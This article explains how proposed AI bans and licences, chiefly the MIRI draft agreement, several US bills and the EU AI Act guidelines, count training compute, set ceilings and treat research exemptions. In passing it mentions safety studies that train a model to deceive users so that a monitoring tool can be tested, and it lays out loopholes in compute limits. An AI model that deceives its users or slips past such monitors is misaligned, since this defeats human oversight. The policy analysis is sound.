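# Limits on computing power and permitted experiments in licensed AI research

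## Why a ban on advanced AI needs rules for exempt research

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would prohibit or pause the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) while letting some research continue under licence. Rules for that research would set how much computing power an experiment may use, how far the systems under study may act without human direction, and which kinds of experiment a laboratory may run. As of December 2026, no country has such rules in force, and there are only draft treaty text, a handful of bills in the US Congress and a discussion draft. California has had a statute on advanced AI since 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but does not stop any experiment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines how the state is putting the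 law into practice.

The best-developed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superhuman AI. Its Technical Governance Team published this example agreement, the MIRI draft agreement, in November 2025. In its *Summary* of the text, MIRI argues that building a superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, and that states should therefore agree not to do it. MIRI says the delay is meant to give researchers time to work out how to design such systems safely. The ban's purpose therefore depends on research that a carelessly written ban would also stop.

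A statute against all further training of advanced AI models would also prohibit some safety research. For example, a team testing whether a monitoring tool can catch a model that deceives its users first needs a model that deceives. A common way to get one is to train an existing model further until it deceives, which the statute would make illegal. Researchers could still work on theory and study existing models without altering them, but much safety work consists of changing a model and observing the effects.

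If the statute exempts "safety research" without defining the term, a company could file its next flagship model as a safety experiment. Even honest safety work can make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this method, and companies then used it to turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for. An official reading the original research proposals would have had good grounds to approve them.

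Small experiments can also undermine a ban through their results. A team may stay far below any limit on computing power and still discover a training method that lets someone else reach a dangerous capability with a tenth of the chips. MIRI argues for restricting certain research as well as large training runs because better algorithms and hardware keep making dangerous capabilities easier to reach.

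### Training, inference and the size of a run

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a procedure for turning an input into an output. A training run is any computation that adjusts the parameters. The first run, usually the largest, turns random parameters into a model that can write and reason. Post-training changes the behaviour of an existing model, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples, or by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Inference is running the model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, without changing its parameters.

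An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as writing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again. It does this through inference, which does not change its parameters. An agent could therefore do much of an AI researcher's work, and a limit on training would not apply until the agent started a training run of its own.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure the total work in a run, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measure a chip's speed.

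DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in a real training run, so it would need about 240 years to train the model on its own. DeepSeek used some 2,000 chips of a related type and finished in about two months. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025.

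Drafters set limits in FLOP because an inspector can check hardware more easily than intentions or software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government that knows how many chips a laboratory has and how long they ran can calculate an upper bound on the training done there, but it cannot tell from those figures what the training was for.

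### Forbidding, approving and reporting

A FLOP threshold has no effect until the law attaches a consequence to exceeding it, so two regimes with the same threshold can treat the same experiment quite differently. For example, a study that needs 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixtieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, would exceed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, but whether it could proceed would depend on that consequence.

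If the threshold is a compute ceiling, a study that exceeds it is illegal, however good the reasons for the study. The threshold may instead be an oversight trigger, which imposes duties on the research team without banning the study. If the team must obtain approval, it submits an application and waits, and the outcome depends on an official's judgement, the length of the queue and how much of its code the team will show. If the team only has to report the study, it files a form and can start the same day. The government then knows about the study but can stop it only if another provision gives it the power.

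A ceiling on computing power is simple to enforce because the agency has to do little more than count how much each run uses. However, it blocks harmless runs just above the limit and allows worrying ones just below it. Requiring approval for experiments can correct both mistakes if the agency employs people who can tell harmless proposals from worrying ones. Such people are scarce, and many of them work for the companies that would be applying. Requiring reports burdens researchers the least, and it builds the record of actual experiments that an agency would need before it could set a sensible ceiling.

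A threshold's name can mislead readers about what happens when a training run crosses it. The MIRI draft agreement prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) and has a "Monitored Threshold" at 10²², above which permitted training needs approval as well as reporting. Whoever runs the training must report the code, the data and the estimated FLOP to an international body, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors on site must also approve the run, and the Coalition Technical Body can pause it at any point if the findings are alarming.

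### Which proposals reach research

A rule can require approval before a training run, before a company uses the finished model internally, or before it releases the model to the public. In most experiments, a team trains a model, studies it and writes up the results, but never releases it. A rule that applies only at release therefore needs no research exemption, but it leaves nearly all experiments unregulated, including dangerous ones. Requiring approval before training covers every experiment above the rule's threshold, so the drafters have to decide which ones may go ahead.

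Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the broadest of the US bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the Sanders-Casar bill), on 23 September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Three other bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would regulate frontier models, the most capable of their time, without banning them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer, 2026).

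| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Before training | Before use or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Example treaty; no state has adopted it | Ban above the ceiling, approval above a lower trigger | Ban on deploying superintelligence |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Bill | Pause until an agency has rules; after that, firms submit plans | Approval before public deployment |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No general approval, but possible bounds on development | Government tests before internal or external deployment |
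| MONITOR Act | Bill | No approval | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised | No approval | No routine approval; power to block dangerous models |

Of the proposals, the MIRI draft agreement would restrict laboratory research the most. It would move every cluster of chips above the capacity of 16 H100s into monitored facilities. MIRI estimates that this is about the size of a cluster in a well-funded university laboratory and would have cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the treaty would cover academic groups as well as large companies. The draft does include explicit exceptions. The Coalition Technical Body may authorise specialised training runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes, and the article on research exempts work that neither advances general capabilities towards superintelligence nor undermines verification. The scope of that exemption depends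 heavily on who decides whether an experiment advances general capabilities.

The Sanders-Casar bill would affect research through how it defines the systems it bans. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and proposes up to 20 years in prison for violations. The summary contains no exemption for research. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of medical breakthroughs, which suggests that some other work would be allowed, but not how much. Roll Call also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Read literally, that would cover the deceptive model in the monitoring test above, even if the model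 were fairly weak. But the bill would also have the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems. Removing a capability normally means post-training a model that has it, so the bill would seem to need to permit some experiments on the systems it prohibits.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The draft is the hardest of the three regulatory texts to classify. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before both internal and external deployment. AI companies use new models in their own research, often before releasing them to the public. Testing before internal deployment would therefore affect what a finished model may help build, although it would not restrict the training run.

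The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the obvious input, so CAISI could presumably use this clause to impose something close to a compute ceiling. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, so a law signed in January 2027 would not bring them into force until July 2028. The power to issue emergency halting orders, however, would start almost at once. Rep. Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that this power is meant for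 models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which his office announced on 3 December 2026, would require a licence to release a model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. By their account, a laboratory would not need the licence for a model that it trains and studies but never releases. This spares safety researchers an application, but it also spares a company that uses a very capable unreleased model to develop the next one.

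The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Trahan has since released a revision. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July text covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The duties it imposes on them mostly involve documents and audits. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable commentary, describes a system in which government-licensed private verification organisations would judge the biggest developers' safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department would intervene only if a catastrophic risk were imminent.

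The July bill places developers under oversight at 10²⁶, while the MIRI draft agreement prohibits training above 10²⁴. Because these thresholds trigger different rules, the gap between them does not mean that the bill is a hundred times more permissive.

A still lighter approach is to monitor research without requiring approval for it. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, one of its sponsors, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop their successors on their own. It would not prohibit any experiments. None of the three regulatory texts that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, so a state could still write rules that apply before training even if Congress passed a text whose rules begin at release.

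### The decisions a drafter has to take

Whoever writes rules that begin before training has to settle a series of points, and the early answers constrain the later ones.

1. What counts towards an experiment's computing power. The July FRONTIER Act adds later substantial modifications to the original training run. A research ceiling that counted the original run in the same way would put even a tiny fine-tuning study of a large model over the line before it began.
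2. How high the ceiling on a single training run should be, and whether post-training needs a lower one.
3. Whether to limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into capabilities research, meaning research whose results make AI systems more able in general. A ceiling on single runs does not limit how many runs a company makes.
4. How much autonomy the systems under study may have, since agents work through inference and a training ceiling does not reach them.
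5. Which experiments are free, which need supervision, and which stay banned whatever their size.
6. Whether the draft lets useful work through when someone applies it to safety experiments that researchers have actually carried out.
7. How fast better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability requires, and so how fast a fixed ceiling loses its effect.
8. Who may change the limits, on what evidence, and how quickly.

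## Counting the computing power an experiment uses

A limit on computing power needs a rule for what to count. Without one, two careful people can get FLOP totals for the same experiment that differ by a factor of more than 100, because one counts only the final training run and the other also counts the computing used to produce the earlier models and data it relied on.

### The size of a single run

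Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so producing a prediction (the forward pass) costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. At each layer of the network, this takes two calculations about as large as the forward one. One finds how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's input, which the layer before needs. The backward pass therefore costs about 4 FLOP per parameter. The compute accounts in *RRISE* (2026), a paper on certifying how robust a model is, use the same ratio of two forward passes to one backward pass. Together the two passes give the standard estimate:

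training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹¹), or about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP.

The formula fits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the active parameters, which is about right, and 6 × 10²⁵ using all of them, which is far too high. A rule that includes the formula should therefore specify active parameters.

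The other method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. An H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so 64 of them at 40% utilisation would finish the 8-billion-parameter run in a little over 13 days. At 100% utilisation they would perform 7.2 × 10²² FLOP in the same time, which is the upper bound for an inspector who knows only the chips and the dates. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) applies similar reasoning to companies that rent out chips, which can treat a customer's total use as an upper bound on any single job even if they don't know what the job was.

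Both methods are in official use in the European Union. Its AI law, the AI Act, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training computation passes 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives the developer extra duties. The counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the Act but do not bind the courts. In the annex, the AI Office (2025), the Commission body that supervises these models, lets developers choose their method. One worked example is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another model has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The smaller model took more computation, so a limit on parameters is a poor substitute for one on FLOP.

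Drafters should be wary of copying the annex's footnote on when the formula may be used. The formula omits the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The AI Office permits this shortcut if a model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input, a test that almost every language model passes. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on scaling laws, which the annex cites, instead compares the input length with the model's internal width, which is far smaller than its number of parameters. By that standard, the omitted work in a typical 8-billion-parameter model equals the work the formula counts when the input is roughly 50,000 tokens long.

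The AI Office also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30% of the reported figure. The earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. The wider margin does little harm when passing a threshold only means more paperwork. But under a ceiling of 10²⁴, a laboratory could report 8 × 10²³ in good faith and actually use 1.04 × 10²⁴, which exceeds the limit. The rule setting the ceiling would have to specify whether the estimate or the true figure determines compliance.

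### Numerical precision

Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in the 8-bit format FP8 as in the 16-bit format FP16. If a rule converted everything into FP16 operations, a laboratory could switch to FP8 and do twice as many operations under the same limit.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the count in MIRI's draft agreement as either the FP16-equivalent operations or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. The paper does not spell out the conversion, but its measure of chip capacity weights operations by bit length. With that weighting, a 32-bit operation counts as two, while an 8-bit operation still counts as one, so switching from 16-bit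 to 8-bit operations does not lower the count.

At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s running in FP8 reach 10²² FLOP, the draft's threshold for requiring approval, in 7.3 days. If the count is converted to FP16, the same chips could run for 14.6 days before needing approval.

The AI Office counts every operation once, whatever its precision. This gives the same total as the MIRI draft for 8-bit and 16-bit training. For the 8-billion-parameter run in 32-bit numbers, the total would be 2.9 × 10²² under the AI Office's rule and 5.8 × 10²² under the MIRI draft. The AI Office's rule is easier to apply, and the MIRI draft's higher count mainly affects unoptimised research code.

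### Trial runs, synthetic data and teacher models

Suppose the team trains its 8-billion-parameter model partly on text from a larger "teacher" model. This is a form of distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs. The teacher has 70 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It generates 400 billion tokens, which requires only forward passes and takes 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, and the team keeps the best quarter. Before the main run, the team also tries 50 combinations of training settings, called a hyperparameter search, and discards the trial models. Each trial uses 1% of the main run's computation, so the search adds 1.4 × 10²² FLOP.

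The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, explicitly including large-scale hyperparameter searches that do so. The definition leaves unclear whether a search and the main run count as one run or two. Generating text doesn't change a model's parameters, so the computing power a teacher model uses to write training text for another model seems to fall outside the count.

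For Europe's cumulative total, the AI Office starts from all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the computation used to generate the teacher's text, even the three quarters that the team discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. The total excludes the teacher's own training and any computation that helped only through what people learned from it, which would normally include the search.

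Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object to narrow counts of this kind. They would include everything a developer spends to produce the final system, including discarded branches and training a teacher model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to train it. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final guidelines do not, so the distillation loophole that worried them most remains open in Europe.

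They do make an exception for resources that anyone can already download, because records of their origin are unreliable and everyone has access to them. A developer could abuse the exception by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it, so they suggest that regulators still count whatever the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before the project began.

The broadest count is in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. It counts the earlier computations that could have changed a given output of a model, which together form the output's "compute causal graph". The graph includes the inference that produced the output, the model's training and the preparation of its data. If another AI model wrote some of the data, the graph includes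 that model's training too, and so on back to a point where a person significantly changed the input. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference. Trial models that people discard on their own judgement do not count.

| Counting rule | What it adds up for this experiment | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, per run | Main run, possibly with the search | 2.9 × 10²² or 4.3 × 10²² |
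| European guidelines, cumulative | Main run and all the teacher's text | 8.5 × 10²² |
| Casper and colleagues, public teacher | Main run, search and teacher's text | 9.9 × 10²² |
| Casper and colleagues, team's own teacher | The same, plus the teacher's training | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Aguirre | Main run, teacher's text and teacher's training | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |

Aguirre's total is about 220 times the count for the main run alone. He pairs his method with a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which leaves ample room for such an experiment. Combined with the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, his method would prohibit almost any study that trains on a large model's outputs. The method would also be hard to apply to ordinary web text, because some of that text came from chatbots and the count would in principle include their training. The AI Office excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable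 to tell it from other public data.

The narrower MIRI count limits distillation from new models, because the ceiling would apply to every new teacher as well. However, a team could distill from an existing model that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the new model's count would still start from zero. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose two remedies for reused models. Regulators could cover the new model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, or they could divide the threshold by about ten, because the paper estimates that reuse cuts the computation needed by at most that factor. Either remedy would be easier to administer than a full causal graph, though the factor of ten comes from experiments that were not designed to measure it. The MIRI draft relies instead on a list of approved techniques for runs above 10²²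 FLOP, so its inspectors could refuse distillation case by case.

Both the European guidelines and Aguirre's method leave out failed trials on the assumption that a person learns from them. This assumption is weaker when an AI agent runs the search, reads the results and picks the next settings, because the trials then feed into the final model without human judgement. On a literal reading, the same 50 trials would count if an agent chose the settings but not if a researcher did. A licensing rule could avoid this inconsistency by counting all trials in the application, whoever evaluates them.

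The AI Office excludes purely diagnostic work from the count, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Casper and colleagues would exempt anything a developer does only to reduce risks to society, provided it does not also make the model more capable, and would require an itemised, auditable report justifying each exemption. Such exemptions make sense where the count triggers duties for a commercial model, because a company should not face extra duties for testing it. Under a research ceiling, they would let a safety experiment of any size count as zero, so a drafter would do better to count the computation and grant exceptions openly.

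### Successive rounds of post-training

The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, so a small study of a large model does not start out over the limit. But the draft's articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding up successive rounds. A team could run twelve rounds of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP on the same model, for a total of 1.08 × 10²³, without having to report any of them.

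Under European guidance, a developer's own fine-tuning counts towards the cumulative total. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold of 15%, whether in one round or several. They derive it from published scaling data, in which about 14.4% more training computation reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, enough to distinguish from random variation.

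Relative tests allow the most computation for modifying the largest models. For DeepSeek-V3, 15% of the original training computation is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP and a third is about 1.1 × 10²⁴, both well above the MIRI draft's allowance for post-training. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation. A fixed allowance with a running total is therefore safer for research on powerful existing models. It would require records of which model each run started from. The total would also have to be tracked for each model as well as each team, because otherwise two laboratories could get around the limit by taking turns modifying the same model.

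### Inference

Some inference takes place inside training. In reinforcement learning, a model might write 16 attempts at each problem and then train on only one. If the attempts are equally long, then for each token trained on, writing all 16 takes 32 FLOP per parameter and the update takes 6, so the standard formula would miss more than four fifths of the work. A hardware count includes this work if it covers all the chips involved. *Thomson* (2026) uses such a count to report the computation for the Thomson language models by the European method. During each reinforcement-learning stage, 32 extra chips ran a model that graded the answers, and the paper counts them as a separate block.

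*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing thresholds and found none that attaches duties to inference after training. The MIRI draft's training limits leave it out too. Because extra inference can make up for less training, Pistillo and Villalobos would convert one into the other, counting a thousand times the normal inference per request as roughly a hundred times the training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the logarithms of the two amounts, each with its own weight. Both schemes are a poor basis for a prohibition because they depend on a conversion rate that varies from task to task.

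Aguirre measures inference separately from training, as a rate. For a model running steadily, the rate is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. His proposed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, so an inspector could check it by counting chips. Total computation for inference would be harder to license in advance, because a trained model can keep running indefinitely.

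### Who settles the remaining doubts

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities. In Europe, the regulator can resolve many of them by talking with developers. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). But CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, which summarizes the AI Office's answers to common questions, reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them.

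The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research before they reach the market, so nobody has had to use these counting rules to decide whether an experiment may take place. A research ban with criminal penalties would leave less room to settle counting questions informally. A laboratory would need to know before it started whether its hyperparameter search counted. It would be safest to state this in the licence and show how the total for the approved experiment is calculated.

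## Setting the ceiling on a single training run

After deciding what to count, a drafter has to choose a number. The published proposals use figures from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP, a 100,000-fold range, and attach very different consequences to them.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote a 2023 draft treaty whose main provision is a global compute cap. The cap would ban the development of AI systems above a threshold that states agree on. States would also have to test emergency response plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate an agency to enforce the cap.

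Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also circulated a draft bill in Congress. Politico published the draft in October 2026. A company spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) said the bill represents the proposals in a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June.

| Proposal and status | Figure | What happens there |
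|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement (example treaty) | 10²⁴ FLOP, new training | Ban above this figure |
| | 10²³ FLOP, post-training | Ban above this figure, including for models older than the agreement |
| | 10²² FLOP | Report and approval before the run starts |
| | 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Miotti's global compute cap (draft treaty) | An agreed threshold | Ban on developing systems above it |
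| Aguirre's caps (essay) | 10²⁷ FLOP behind any output | Hard limit |
| | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Hard limit on the speed of operation |
| | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Reporting |
| Sanders-Casar bill (bill) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Pause until a new department has staff and rules, then a charter |
| Anthropic's draft bill (company proposal) | 10²⁵ FLOP, plus a test of revenue or spending | Testing, publication and outside evaluation, but no ban |

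The proposals also differ in how they treat research. The MIRI draft's exceptions for approved purposes can cover runs above the ceiling. Aguirre's caps apply to any model output, whatever the purpose. Anthropic's framework would leave out nearly all academic work even without an exemption, because it applies only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

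### Why the MIRI team chose 10²⁴

MIRI's team would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but argues that nobody can reliably tell what a model will be capable of until after its training, when it may be too late to contain it. A laboratory can estimate the FLOP of a run before starting it, so inspectors can refuse permission before the model exists.

Scher and colleagues give another reason to act that early. If a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take much more invasive inspection. They would need the same controls for a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because it could find better algorithms that made up for a shortage of chips.

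FLOP are also a practical measure because they correspond closely to cost, outsiders can check them by monitoring chips, and they track capability at least roughly. A fixed number leaves less room for dispute than a description. Scher and colleagues compare such a limit to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

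Scaling laws are of limited help in deciding where to set the ceiling. AI companies use them to predict how well a large model will do. The laws relate the FLOP in a training run to the model's error when it predicts text, but a regulator cannot tell from that error whether the model could design a weapon or replace an AI researcher. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible during a halt that froze both, but not while both are improving quickly.

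Given this uncertainty, MIRI argues for a low ceiling. It compares the choice to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. MIRI set the ceiling slightly below the computation used to train several strong models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its successor DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI did not consider even the most advanced models of that time dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought they might be close, because companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices trying to make biological weapons.

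The gap between the ceiling and those models also leaves a margin for better algorithms. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, and it cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the starting date would be equivalent to a run of 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 2025 methods. The ceiling would therefore permit new models about as capable as DeepSeek-V3 and possibly more capable than gpt-oss-120B. MIRI suspects that progress has recently been much faster than this estimate, which would use up the margin sooner.

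A drafter must also decide whether the ceiling should prevent superintelligence or stop AI from improving at all. Someone worried mainly about job losses might want a ceiling so low that no new model surpassed the existing ones. MIRI has the narrower aim of preventing unacceptably dangerous models, which it hopes are still some way beyond the best existing ones. It does not know how far beyond, so for now it recommends staying below the frontier. The two aims would lead to different ceilings if researchers learned where the danger starts.

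MIRI set the lower threshold, where approval begins, at 10²² FLOP so that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues add that models of this size have so far appeared harmless. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would see the code and could test the finished models, so the Coalition Technical Body could tell whether algorithms were improving despite the ban on research.

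One argument for a higher ceiling is that larger runs are easier to detect. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips working on one of 10²⁴. The team gave this little weight and relied instead on a limit on the size of undeclared clusters, which would make a prohibited run very slow for anyone trying to avoid inspection.

### The limit of 16 chips

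The MIRI draft allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them. Because this caps computing speed while the training thresholds cap total computation, the protection it gives depends on how long 16 chips would take to reach a threshold.

In the 8-bit format FP8, an H100 has a peak speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At this speed, a run of 10²² FLOP would take 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or two years.

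Scher and colleagues describe these settings as realistic but optimistic. In FP16 at 40% utilisation, the same chips would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. Some newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers at about twice their 8-bit speed. The draft's measure of chip capacity weights operations by bit length, so this extra speed would not lower the number of chips permitted. If a team could train well with 4-bit numbers, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year without declaring its cluster.

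The table applies the FP8 settings to training runs of other sizes. Its costs are scaled from MIRI's estimate of around a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Size of run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.8 hours | 1.7 minutes | 1 second | $100 |
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes | $10,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes | $100,000 |
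| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours | $1 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years | 117 days | 28 hours | $10 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2,000 years | 32 years | 117 days | $1 billion |

For new models, the cluster limit works much as MIRI intended. A two-year training run would be longer than any before it, and MIRI thinks inspectors might detect it. The owner of a small cluster could pass 10²² FLOP in a week without approval, but MIRI is much less worried about models of that size.

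The cluster limit does far less to enforce the post-training ceiling. An undeclared cluster could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, starting from a large model that anyone can download. To make that run take two years as well, the draft would have to lower the limit to 1.6 H100-equivalents, which would subject single workstations to inspection. Scher and colleagues mention a possible reduction to eight chips, but the run would still take only 146 days. A drafter who considers post-training dangerous would need another way to detect it, such as researcher interviews or whistleblower protections, which the draft includes for other purposes.

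The definition of a cluster is broad enough to prevent some obvious ways around the limit. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same task. Three servers in one building, each with eight H100s, would exceed the limit. So would two groups of 16 H100s in different cities that trained one model over a slow connection, although an inspector would have a much harder time discovering them.

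Finding small clusters is the weakest part of the scheme. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that clusters near the limit of 16 chips probably cannot be monitored reliably. The draft requires governments to make reasonable efforts to track chip sales but does not require them to register every chip.

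For a laboratory with a larger cluster, the main burden would be paperwork and inspection. Governments would have 120 days to locate all such clusters and submit a register, then update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the Coalition Technical Body. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. A university might have to move its chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues compare to ordinary cloud computing.

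### How much training a dangerous system needs

The main objection to the MIRI draft's ceiling is that nobody knows how much training a dangerous system needs. MIRI agrees, and calls the ceiling a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. The approval trigger involves a similar gamble. Nobody inspects the code for training runs below 10²² FLOP, so the agreement would depend on the hope that even illegally developed algorithms could not produce a superintelligence with so little computation.

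One commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough. A single H100 could do that much computation in about 27 hours, and a cluster at the 16-chip limit could do it in under two. The commenter thinks a ceiling of 10²⁰ would be very impractical to enforce, and so would design a plan that does not depend on it.

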